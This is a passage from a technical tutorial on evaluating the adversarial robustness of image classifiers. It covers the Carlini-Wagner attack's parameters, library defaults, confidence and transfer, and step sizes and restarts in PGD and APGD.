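Each inner run starts again from the original image with a fresh optimiser, so nothing carries over from one value of $c$ to the next except the bounds and the best image so far. (The paper also proposes random starting points near the image, which this code leaves out.)

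The attack records the best image found because the last image of a run is often not the best one and may not be adversarial at all. Once the target class leads, the distance term pulls the image back towards the original until that class no longer leads. The logit term then pushes the image out again, so it moves back and forth across the boundary. The record covers every step at every $c$, so an extra round takes longer but can never make the result worse.

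An image file stores only 256 levels per value, so Carlini and Wagner round the result. Rounding can make the attack fail when the image is this close to the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 image, typical rounding errors add up to an L2 distance of about 0.06, and the attack's mean distance for the easiest target class was only 0.17. The attack repairs these failures with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, which always worked in their tests.

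### When the inner run is too short

In the simplified network with a threshold of 0.25, the first four of the nine rounds try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and only 1 succeeds. Each later round tries the midpoint between the largest failure and the smallest success. The values 0.55 and 0.325 succeed, 0.2125 fails, 0.269 succeeds and 0.241 fails. The smallest value that succeeds is 0.269, which is 8% above the threshold.

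The search assumes that a failed run means $c$ was too small, but the run may have been too short. The most useful values of $c$ also need the most steps, because the gradients of the two loss terms nearly cancel as the image nears the boundary. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 crosses the boundary after 2 steps with $c = 10$, 15 steps with $c = 1$ and 132 steps with $c = 0.269$.

With only ten steps per run, the attack fails at $c = 1$, although that is four times the threshold. The search jumps to 10, succeeds, and then works down through 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125 to 1.56. After nine rounds it is still at six times the threshold. More rounds can't make up for short runs, because the lower bound only moves up and the search can never return to 1. The error is always towards a larger $c$ and a longer perturbation. If even the largest $c$ fails, the tester records an image as safe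 that a longer run would have broken.

Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and they ran 10,000 steps "for completeness". The sample script in Carlini (2016), *test_attack.py*, also uses 1,000 steps. However, the 92% figure comes from ordinarily trained networks. An adversarially trained network's decision boundary is further from the input, so 1,000 steps may not be enough.

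### Cost and library defaults

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. The paper's comparison of objectives used 200,000 steps for one image and one target class, or 400,000 queries. Attacking all nine wrong classes of a CIFAR-10 image this way takes 3.6 million queries, while a 20-step PGD run takes 40.

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attack was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but they considered the running time acceptable because no image took longer than a few minutes and a graphics processor could run hundreds of L2 attacks at once. The slowdown matters little to an attacker with one image, but much more to anyone who needs millions of adversarial examples. Rony (2019) argues in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* that the attack needs too many iterations to be practical for training a robust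 model.

Most researchers run the attack from a software library, and the libraries' default compute budgets differ widely. Foolbox and AdverTorch, which contains Royal Bank of Canada's *carlini_wagner.py* (2018), keep the large budget of Carlini's code. CleverHans, which Carlini helped write, used far smaller defaults, according to the parameter list in a mailing-list thread, *implementing Carlini-Wagner attack* (2018). Perceptron Robustness Benchmark has the same defaults as CleverHans. The ARES library from thu-ml has even smaller ones, and adversarial-attacks-pytorch does not search over $c$.

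| Implementation | Values of $c$ | Steps for each | First $c$ | Step size | Early abort | Most steps per image and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, modified copy | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | off | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | on | 90,000 |
| AdverTorch | 9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | on | 90,000 |
| CleverHans, 2018 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | on | 5,000 |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark | 5 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | on | 5,000 |
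| ARES | 4 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.2 | not listed | 800 |
| adversarial-attacks-pytorch | 1 | 50 | 1 | 0.01 | not listed | 50 |

Two papers that both report "the C&W L2 attack with default settings" may thus differ in budget by a factor of 1,800. With a smaller budget of four rounds, a search that starts at 0.01 can try 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. If the first success comes at 10, no rounds are left to refine that value. ARES takes steps 20 times larger than Foolbox does, which makes up for some of the missing iterations, but according to a comment in Carlini's code, larger steps "converge faster to less accurate results".

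A single fixed $c$ is riskier. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) suggests fixing $c$ to speed up the attack, which may be fine for an ordinary network if the value is well chosen. But if the target class is 2 logits behind and the boundary is at a distance of 2, the threshold is 4, and an attack with $c = 1$ settles a quarter of the way to the boundary, however long it runs. The adversarial-attacks-pytorch documentation warns that the default $c$ makes adversarial images hard to get and recommends a higher value "like 1", but the listed default is already 1, so the warning is probably left over from an older version.

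Early abort saves time less predictably. AdverTorch, and Carlini's code when the option is on, check the loss after every tenth of the steps and end the run if the loss has stopped falling. Carlini's code requires a drop of 0.01% since the last check, while AdverTorch requires only 0.0001%. When $c$ is far too small, the run converges quickly, so stopping it does no harm. But both programs sum the loss over all the images in a batch and stop the run for all of them at once. If a few images with a large $c$ dominate the sum, the run may end while another image is still making slow progress, so the result for one image can depend on which others are in its batch.

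The Foolbox documentation uses the same name for a different behaviour, in which the inner run stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example. Carlini (2016) does stop at the first valid solution in *l0_attack.py*, which minimises the number of changed pixels, because the inner run there only has to indicate which pixels to leave alone. In the L2 attack, stopping there would skip the phase in which the distance term shortens the perturbation, and only later rounds with a smaller $c$ could recover some of that reduction. A user who wants the smallest distance should switch the option off or check what the installed version does.

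More steps or search rounds make the attack stronger but less efficient. Carlini (2016), in the notes to *nn robust attacks*, describes every setting as this kind of trade-off, but a fixed $c$ can weaken the attack by being either too small or too large.

### The L-infinity variant

For the L∞ norm, Carlini and Wagner first tried minimizing $c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$ and got very poor results, because gradient descent kept alternating between pixels. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the distance term reduces only the first change, while the logit term may increase the second, so the next step can leave them at 0.49 and 0.50. A good L∞ perturbation usually has many pixels at or near the maximum change, and those changes all have to shrink together.

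Their solution penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \left(|\delta_i| - \tau\right)^+$$

With $\tau = 0.45$, the penalty applies to both the 0.50 and 0.49 changes, and both shrink. The paper omits the absolute value around $\delta_i$, presumably by mistake, since large negative changes would then go unpenalized. An independent implementation, *attack_cw.py*, uses the absolute value.

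The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. No pixel can change by more than that, so at first the penalty is zero and the attack can use any adversarial example. If every change ends up below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from the solution it just found. Otherwise it stops. This "warm start" saves most of the computation, and Carlini and Wagner say it makes the L∞ variant about as fast as the L2 attack from one starting point. The search over $c$ is also simpler, since it doubles a very low initial value until the attack succeeds, with no halving afterwards.

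At each threshold $\tau$, the version in *attack_cw.py* tries five values of $c$ with up to 1,000 steps each. It then multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and repeats, going as low as 1/256. That takes up to 53 thresholds, so the limit is 265,000 steps per image. The attack usually takes fewer, because the code skips ahead when the largest change is already below the threshold and stops a run that makes no progress.

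Carlini and Wagner's search improved on earlier attacks much less in L∞ than in L2. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, with the easiest target class for each image, their L2 attack needed a mean distance of 0.17, while DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear at each step, needed 0.85. In L∞ the main comparison was with the iterative gradient sign method, a forerunner of PGD, which they ran at many radii to find the smallest one that worked. Both methods succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. The largest change averaged 0.013 for their L∞ attack and 0.014 for the iterative method on random target classes, and 0.019 against 0.023 on the hardest ones. On the easiest target classes the iterative method did better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092. Their L∞ attack had a larger advantage on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where it needed a third of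 the iterative method's distance to reach the least likely class. But on small images, simple sign steps inside a fixed radius were almost as good as the full search. Mądry and colleagues built adversarial training on these steps a year later.

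## The confidence parameter

Carlini and Wagner set the confidence parameter κ to zero in their main experiments, so the original attack stops just past the decision boundary. This suits a minimum-norm attack, but the resulting images are fragile, because rounding the pixels or switching to a slightly different network can restore the correct classification. A larger κ pushes the images further past the boundary, because the margin loss $f$ can then fall as low as −κ.

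Suppose the target class starts 3 logits behind the leading class, so $f = 3$. As the attack closes the gap, $f$ falls to 0, where the two classes tie. With κ = 0, $f$ goes flat at the tie. With κ = 20, it keeps falling, reaching −5 when the target leads by 5, and goes flat only when the target leads by 20. Before it goes flat, $f$ has the same slope for every κ.

If the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, the target class is at least $e^{\kappa}$ times as probable as any other. With ten classes, its probability is then at least 94.3% at κ = 5 and 99.96% at κ = 10. At κ = 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so κ = 20 and κ = 50 give the same computed target probability even though their logits differ.

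Carlini's instructions ask for a network without its softmax layer. If a user supplies probabilities by mistake, no class can lead by more than 1, so the attack cannot reach any κ above 1. The program for the L0 attack, which minimises the number of changed pixels, checks for this mistake and stops with an error. It also uses a fixed lead of 0.01 logits instead of an adjustable κ.

### A lead below κ counts as a failure

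Carlini's L2 code uses κ in both the loss and the test for success. Before looking for the highest logit, the test subtracts κ from the target's logit or, in an untargeted attack, adds κ to the correct class's logit. With κ = 5, an image on which the target leads by 3 fails the test, so the code does not store it, even though the network misclassifies it. If no image in the run passes, the search raises the penalty constant $c$, as it would if no image had crossed the decision boundary.

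If no run reaches κ, the code returns the array of zeros that it used as the initial value of its best image. Pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, so this array is a uniform grey picture. A tester who feeds the returned images to the network and counts errors will score the grey picture as a success whenever the network's label for it differs from the correct class, which happens about nine times in ten with ten equally common classes. A tester who recognises the grey picture and records a failure may also be wrong, because the code could have found a misclassified image and discarded it for not reaching κ.

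### The cost in distance, penalty constant and steps

A linear example shows the price of confidence. Suppose the correct class leads by $M = 4$ logits and the gradient of the margin has an L2 norm of $s = 8$ everywhere. A perturbation of length $d$ in the best direction lowers the margin by $8d$. To put the wrong class ahead by κ, it has to lower the margin by $4 + \kappa$, so the shortest distance is

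$$d(\kappa) = \frac{M + \kappa}{s}$$

The smallest penalty constant that works for the original attack, $2G/s^2$ for a gap of $G$ logits, becomes $2(M+\kappa)/s^2$. The last column below gives the number of steps that plain gradient descent needs with $c = 1$ and a step size of 0.01.

| κ | Smallest L2 distance | Smallest $c$ that works | Steps at $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 7 |
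| 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 15 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 69 |

The distance and the minimum constant $c$ both grow in proportion to $M + \kappa$, so both are six times larger at κ = 20 than at κ = 0. The number of steps grows faster, because $c = 1$ is only slightly above the minimum at κ = 20.

A run of 50 steps at $c = 1$ would fail at κ = 20, even though the image crosses the boundary on the seventh step. The code would reject more than 40 misclassified images and raise $c$ to 10. If an implementation fixes $c$ at 1, the attack settles at a distance of $cs/2 = 4$, where the wrong class leads by 28, so it cannot reach κ = 50 with any number of steps.

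The attack needs a larger distance to reach the same κ on networks with smaller gradients. If adversarial training halved the gradient norm to 4 and left the margin at 4, the attack at κ = 20 would need a distance of 6.0 and a $c$ of at least 3. Pixels also have a limited range, so if κ is large enough, there may be no valid image that reaches it.

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) ran the L2 attack on a network that grades how clearly an object shows in a CT scan. The success rate hardly changed up to κ ≈ 0.5, then dropped sharply once the required lead exceeded what the optimiser could reach. They attribute the flat stretch to the images found at small κ already having a larger lead than required.

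### Inside a fixed radius

With κ, PGD with the margin loss maximises

$$\min\left(-M(x), \; \kappa\right)$$

where $M(x)$ is the margin. An L∞ limit of $\varepsilon$ caps how far the margin can move. In a linear network the largest possible change is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and an L1 norm of 200, the margin can fall by about 6.3. If it starts at 4, the wrong class can lead by at most 2.3, and any larger κ is out of reach.

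An unreachable κ does much less harm in PGD than in the original attack, because PGD counts any misclassification inside the radius as a success, whatever κ is. The loss never flattens, so the attack keeps climbing until it runs out of steps. In this example, κ = 20 and κ = 50 give exactly the same run.

κ also cannot help PGD reach the decision boundary. As long as the network classifies the image correctly, the margin $M(x)$ is positive, so $\min(-M(x), κ) = -M(x)$ for every $κ \ge 0$. Two runs from the same starting point, with κ = 0 and κ = 50, therefore have the same gradients and take the same steps until the first misclassified image. If the tester counts an input as broken as soon as any image along the way fools the network, both settings must give the same robust accuracy.

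Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with a radius of 0.3, 40 steps and one restart. Robust accuracy was 94.0% under the ordinary version of the attack, presumably with κ = 0, and 93.9% with κ = 50. The gap is about ten of the 10,000 test images, and different random starting points could account for it.

Runs with different κ differ once the image crosses the decision boundary. In the linear example, starting from the original image with steps of 2/255, each step lowers the margin by about 1.57. The network therefore misclassifies the image after the third step, with the wrong class ahead by 0.7. With κ = 0 the gradient is then zero and the image stops changing. With κ of 3 or more, the attack takes a fourth step, reaches the edge of the allowed region and ends with a lead of 2.3.

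Many programs keep only the last image of a run, and whether a larger κ then helps depends on how the attack updates the image. With plain sign steps, κ = 0 is safe because an image that has crossed the boundary stops moving. With a larger κ, the attack keeps stepping and, on a curved loss, can occasionally step back across. With momentum, past gradients keep moving the image after the loss has gone flat, so a larger lead gives some protection. The original attack gains more from a positive κ when only the last image is kept, because that image hovers around the boundary at κ = 0 but around a lead of 4 at κ = 4.

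Rounding to 256 levels moves each pixel value by at most 0.5/255. In the linear example, this shifts the margin by at most 0.39 logits, and typically by only about 0.01 because most of the errors cancel. A κ of 0.4 would therefore keep the image adversarial under any such rounding, but would add 0.05 to the L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner's greedy repair gives smaller perturbations but takes extra computation.

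Attacks need a larger lead against randomised defences. Some of these defences add fresh noise to every input before classifying it, and the attacker cannot know the noise in advance. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each pixel value makes the margin in the linear example vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. With this noise, an image exactly on the boundary fools the network half the time. The PGD image that stopped with a lead of 0.7 fools it about 81% of the time, and the one with a lead of 2.3 about 99.8% of the time.

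### The same κ on different networks

Since κ is in logit units, its effect depends on the scale of the logits. In the linear example, multiplying every logit by 10 raises the margin to 40 and the gradient norm to 80. The smallest distance at κ = 0 stays at 0.5, but at κ = 20 it falls from 3.0 to 0.75.

Defensive distillation changes the scale of real networks' logits even more. The gap between any two logits cannot exceed the L1 norm of all the logits. Going by the averages that Carlini and Wagner measured on natural images, κ = 20 is more than three times this limit on their undistilled network but about 4% of it on the distilled one.

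Logits also vary among ordinary networks. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) plots the top logit of correctly classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The distributions differ between datasets and between classes, and they differ greatly between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on the same ImageNet data. The network that Balli and colleagues attacked outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which they convert into scores for four classes. These scores are even less like ordinary logits, so Balli and colleagues' limit of about 0.5 can't be used to infer what κ an ordinary classifier allows.

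A κ far above the network's usual range also shows up in the logits. Ozbulak and colleagues present three altered copies of an arctic fox image that ResNet-50 labels "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their logits differ vastly. When they ran the L2 attack for 100 steps with κ = 40 on 1,000 images, the confidence reached 100% after a few steps, but the top logit kept rising.

One proposed detection rule flags any image whose top logit is abnormally high for the predicted class. The threshold is the 75th percentile of that logit on correctly classified training images, plus a multiple of the interquartile range. With a multiple of 5, the rule flagged no genuine images on any of the five networks tested. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by choosing a smaller κ, so it mainly catches attackers who raise κ for another purpose, usually to make their adversarial examples transfer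 to other networks.

### Transfer to another network

An adversarial example transfers if it is made on one network, the source, and also fools another, the target. A transfer attack needs no gradients from the target, so gradient masking does not protect against it. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended also testing any defence by making high-confidence examples on an undefended network and checking whether they fool the defended one.

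To test whether higher-confidence adversarial examples transfer better, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, and transferred examples from one to the other with κ between 0 and 40. The success rate rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then levelled off near 100%. With a distilled target network, it reached 100% only at κ = 40. They report no such curves for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

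The linear example suggests why κ helps adversarial images transfer. Two networks with similar training have boundaries in similar but not identical places. An image that has barely crossed the source's boundary may fall short of the target's, and κ moves it a further $\kappa/s$ past the source's boundary. The distilled network needed κ = 40 probably because its boundary lies further from the source's. Its large logits do not by themselves explain this, because κ is measured in the source's logits.

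*An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the MNIST test with 9,000 examples at each κ, using the original attack and a rival that splits the same problem into easier parts. Transfer to a distilled network was low at small κ and peaked at κ = 50. At higher κ, success fell for random and hard target classes because the attacks were less able to find an example even on the undefended source network. In *TREND* (2020), examples from the original attack also transferred better at κ = 30 than at κ = 0, but their L2 and L∞ distances were larger.

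The extra distance complicates these results, since a larger perturbation of any kind tends to transfer better. In the linear example, doubling a finished κ = 0 perturbation gives exactly the κ = 4 perturbation, with no extra optimisation. *Face-Off* (2020), which is about hiding faces from recognition systems, compares raising κ with multiplying the finished perturbation by a factor α on real networks. Both improved transfer, but α had more influence. Raising κ lengthened the run, while multiplying by α added almost no time. The paper recommends κ of at least 5 and α of at least 2, and a smaller κ where running time matters.

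Raising κ has improved transfer less on larger images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the L2 attack transferred much worse than the iterative gradient sign method. A higher κ improved the L2 attack's transfer only slightly and lowered its success on the source network.

Attacks on commercial systems gave a similar result. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, using source networks that the researchers trained themselves. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack was among the worst tested. With VGG source networks, the single-step FGSM raised the error rate by 20 percentage points compared with the reference attack, while the Carlini-Wagner attack made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that attacks which exploit the source network in fine detail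 produce examples that suit only that network. They found that κ was not a good predictor of transfer or a good way to improve it. With a fixed number of iterations, a large κ also left fewer examples to transfer.

### High-confidence examples against an adversarially trained network

Limiting perturbations to a fixed radius limits how much κ can strengthen a transfer attack, as Mądry and colleagues' results on their MNIST network show. They made examples on an independently trained copy of the network and kept every perturbation within 0.3 in L∞. The target network's accuracy was 97.0% with the ordinary margin loss and 96.4% with κ = 50. It already misclassified 1.2% of unperturbed images, so the attacks added 1.8 and 2.4 points of error, respectively. PGD with cross-entropy, using the same copy, was stronger than both and reduced accuracy to 96.0%.

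Examples made on a different architecture with κ = 50 left accuracy at 95.7%. There is no κ = 0 result from that source for comparison, and FGSM was slightly stronger at 95.4%. The margin loss transferred far worse on CIFAR-10, where examples made with it on a copy of the network left accuracy at 78.7%, against 64.2% for 7-step PGD with cross-entropy. An attack with κ = 0 stops as soon as the copy misclassifies the example, whereas one with cross-entropy keeps increasing the loss. The CIFAR-10 results have no κ = 50 row either. A κ = 50 run would have shown how much of the gap this difference explains.

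Without the radius, κ matters much more. Mądry and colleagues had invited other researchers to attack their MNIST network within the 0.3 limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit, arguing that it excluded attacks designed for other norms. They used EAD, the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 term to the original objective:

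$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. With $\beta = 0$, EAD is the original L2 attack. Sharma and Chen made their examples on three undefended networks at once and transferred them to the adversarially trained one. They used 1,000 test images and ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of $c$, with $\beta = 0.01$ for EAD. The table gives the success rate on the defended network, with the mean L2 distance of the successful examples in brackets.

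| κ | Original attack, targeted | EAD, targeted | Original attack, untargeted | EAD, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% (2.48) | 27.4% (3.21) | 4.9% (1.70) | 39.9% (2.64) |
| 30 | 69.4% (4.86) | 85.8% (5.18) | 71.3% (3.70) | 94.5% (4.19) |
| 50 | 92.9% (8.04) | 98.5% (7.71) | 99.1% (5.60) | 99.6% (5.84) |
| 70 | 34.8% (10.88) | 67.2% (10.36) | 99.0% (8.10) | 99.8% (7.72) |

The original attack hardly transferred to this network at κ = 10 but succeeded on more than nine images in ten at κ = 50, so testing only κ = 10 would have been misleading. Targeted success collapsed at κ = 70, most likely because the attack could no longer find examples with such a large lead on the source networks within 1,000 steps. Untargeted success did not, presumably because the attack can choose whichever wrong class is easiest to push that far ahead.

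The L1 term helped most at low confidence, raising targeted success from 1.1% to 27.4% at κ = 10 but only from 92.9% to 98.5% at κ = 50. The original attack's targeted success at κ = 30 was 69.4% with three undefended networks as the source and 4.8% with one.

Sharma and Chen also tuned PGD's radius for transfer. PGD's best targeted success rate was 68.5%, at a radius of 0.6 and a mean L2 distance of 8.95. The original attack matched that rate at κ = 30 with little more than half the distance. For untargeted attacks, PGD reached 99.9% at a distance of 13.27, while the original attack at κ = 50 reached 99.1% at 5.60.

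These results do not lower the network's robust accuracy at 0.3, the radius it was trained against. The largest change to any pixel averaged at least 0.42 in every setting in the table and was close to 1 at κ = 50. Retraining with a larger radius did not work as a defense, since at 0.4 and above the networks learned almost nothing and classified only about 11% of unperturbed images correctly.

In L2, however, the untargeted examples at κ = 50 were smaller than perturbations that the network was trained to withstand, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a distance of 8.4. Mądry and colleagues had also tested their MNIST network under an L2 limit and reported quite good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. Yet at κ = 30 the original attack fooled the network on 71.3% of images, at a mean distance of 3.70, without using its gradients. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer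 attack at the same distance, so the earlier L2 result was probably too optimistic, and gradient masking is a likely cause.

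## Steps and restarts in fixed-radius attacks

PGD with the margin loss has no penalty constant to search for, so the tester only has to decide how to divide up the gradient computations. If each run takes $K$ steps and the tester repeats it from $R$ starting points for each of $T$ target classes, the attack computes $K \times R \times T$ gradients per image, and each gradient takes two queries. On CIFAR-10, 900 gradients per image allow one run of 900 steps, 45 runs of 20 steps, or one run of 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes. The best choice depends on why the attack fails on the remaining images.

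### Why extra steps stop helping

Because PGD's step size is fixed, a run can repeatedly overshoot a peak in the loss. Suppose the loss, as a function of one pixel value, peaks 5 levels above the original value on the 0-to-255 scale, and the step size is 2 levels. The pixel moves to 2, 4 and then 6 levels above the original, then alternates between 4 and 6, never getting closer to the peak than 1 level. A step size of 0.1 levels would get it much closer, but the pixel would need 50 steps to reach the peak and 160 to cross the full range at a radius of 8. In a real attack, thousands of pixel values do this at once, and each one changes the gradients of the others.

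Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, showed how often attacks get stuck in a loop. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so a run that returns to an earlier point without having fooled the network will repeat the same loop and never succeed. They stored a short fingerprint of every perturbation and stopped the run at the first repeat. They tested twelve networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, with up to 1,000 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$.

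On the images that PGD never fooled, the median run entered a loop in fewer than 100 steps on eight of the twelve networks. On two CIFAR-100 networks, most runs had still not looped after 1,000 steps. On every network, PGD took a median of 2 or 3 steps on the images that it did fool. On one of the twelve, a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues had trained with extra unlabelled images, PGD took about 6.2 million steps over the test set, and 99.8% of them were on images that it never fooled.

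Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on each of several images and saw the loss rise steadily, then flatten after a small number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found the same on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing. It used one 20-step run with cross-entropy loss on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, and the average loss stopped rising before the last step.

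A flat loss curve does not show that the attack has finished on every image, because the curve is an average over all images. On Durgule's network trained at radius 0.1, some images were misclassified early and others only after many steps. Durgule also argues that loss curves cannot be used to distinguish strong networks from weak ones, since two adversarially trained networks ended with mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440 but had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% at radius 0.2. However, the loss curves come from attacks at radius 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses are expected. The experiment also used only one small architecture.

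Random step sizes can break the loops without a new run. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) gives every pixel value its own random step size, redrawn at each step between 0 and twice the usual size. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, at radius 0.031, robust accuracy was 47.04% after 20 steps of ordinary PGD and 45.92% after 20 random-sized steps. After 100 steps the figures were 45.29% and 45.20%, so most of the advantage had gone. It lasted longer on MNIST, where robust accuracy after 500 steps was 91.91% with ordinary steps and 91.00% with random ones.

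### How APGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein designed APGD in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* to avoid a fixed step size. It starts with steps large enough to cross the whole allowed region and halves them when progress stalls. The tester chooses only the loss and the number of steps $N$.

```
input: starting point x0, radius ε, loss L, budget N
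η ← 2ε
x_prev ← x0
x_cur ← project(x0 + η · sign(gradient of L at x0))
best ← x0 or x_cur, whichever has the higher loss

for k = 1 to N − 1:
    z ← project(x_cur + η · sign(gradient of L at x_cur))
    x_new ← project(x_cur + 0.75 · (z − x_cur)
                          + 0.25 · (x_cur − x_prev))
    if L(x_new) > L(best):  best ← x_new
    if k is a checkpoint and progress has stalled:
        η ← η / 2
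        x_new ← best
    x_prev ← x_cur;  x_cur ← x_new

return best
```

The update adds three quarters of an ordinary PGD step to one quarter of the previous move. In the one-pixel example, this damps the oscillation between 4 and 6. From 6, the ordinary step is −2 and the previous move was +2, so the pixel moves by $0.75 \times (-2) + 0.25 \times 2 = -1$ and reaches the peak at 5.

The checkpoints fall at fixed fractions of the step budget. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, with a minimum of 6 points. With $N = 100$, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores longer with large steps early on and can refine more often later.

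At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. This catches a loop between two points, where only half the steps raise the loss. It misses a loop of five points with four small rises and one large drop, where 80% of the steps raise the loss. APGD therefore also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change at that checkpoint.

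After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far, because smaller steps search a smaller neighbourhood and should start in the most promising one. If APGD halves the step size at every checkpoint of a 100-iteration run at radius 8/255, it shrinks from 16 pixel levels to an eighth of a level for the last few iterations.

APGD's checkpoints scale with the budget, so a 100-step run differs from the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run. With a larger budget, the loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher. Croce and Hein compared APGD with 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes, on four adversarially trained networks. The PGD runs levelled off at lower losses at every step size, and APGD reached the highest loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps.

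Croce and Hein then ran a larger test on 43 networks, with 100 steps and five restarts for every attack. With the margin loss, APGD left a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 37 networks. This comparison is demanding because a tester would not know in advance which PGD version is best for a given network. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy averaging 49.46% under APGD and 50.42% under the most consistent PGD version. APGD did worse mainly on networks where steps of $2\varepsilon$ worked best throughout, which they take as a sign of gradient masking. Steps that large amount to a random search guided by the gradient.

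Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is stronger than PGD with a fixed step. On seven CIFAR networks with cross-entropy, they found fixed-step PGD about as strong as APGD on three and 7 to 12 points stronger on four. On the Carmon network, one of the four, they report 69.35% accuracy under APGD with five restarts and 62.02% under fixed-step PGD. Croce and Hein's APGD had already reduced accuracy on that network to 61.74% with the same loss and one run of 100 steps. More computation should not make an attack almost 8 points weaker, so something in Doldo and colleagues' set-up probably made APGD less effective. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a paper from September 2026, still relies on APGD and AutoAttack and describes the step budget as the only free parameter.

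### Random restarts

A new start is also worthwhile once a run enters one of the loops Doldo and colleagues describe, because further steps would only repeat the loop. Carlini and Wagner had already proposed restarts for their original attack, to keep gradient descent from getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

 

Carlini and Wagner draw starting points at random from a ball around the original image and run the attack from each for a fixed number of steps. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, so it shrinks as the attack improves. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, with half beyond 99.97% of the radius, so each new run begins about as far from the image as the best adversarial example, but in a random direction.

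*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) tested this scheme on four MNIST networks, some with a "tropical" top layer that earlier work had found robust. Using multiple starting points raised the attack's success rate, and adding a modified form of gradient descent made it succeed almost every time on one network.

Suppose that a single run of PGD fools the network on a given image with probability $p$. The starting points are independent, so $R$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

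$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $R = 20$ this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Raising it to 95% takes 59 runs.

The formula also helps in choosing between more steps and more restarts. If doubling the number of steps raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10, at least one of 10 long runs succeeds 65% of the time, about as often as with 20 short runs, which use the same number of gradients. Longer runs are worthwhile as long as $p$ grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Once most runs have settled into a loop, $p$ stops growing, and the remaining budget should go to new starts.

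Robust accuracy is an average over images, and $p$ differs greatly between them. Suppose that, of 1,000 correctly classified images, the attack fools 500 from any start and 440 have no adversarial example within the radius. Of the other 60, 20 have $p = 0.3$, 20 have $p = 0.05$ and 20 have $p = 0.002$. The middle column gives the expected robust accuracy, and the last column gives what it would be if the 500 images that the attack doesn't always fool all had their average $p$ of 0.014.

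| Runs per image | Robust accuracy | If all 500 had the same $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| 10 | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| 20 | 46.6% | 37.7% |
| 100 | 45.6% | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 44.3% | 0.0% |

The first few runs break the easy images, and later runs mostly repeat earlier failures. The curve is almost flat between 20 and 100 runs, yet 16 of the 20 hardest images have adversarial examples that 100 runs fail to find. A flat curve therefore doesn't show whether the remaining images have no adversarial examples or just a very small chance $p$ that a single run finds one. Even 1,000 failures on one image show only that $p$ is probably below 0.3%.

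### What restarts gained on real networks

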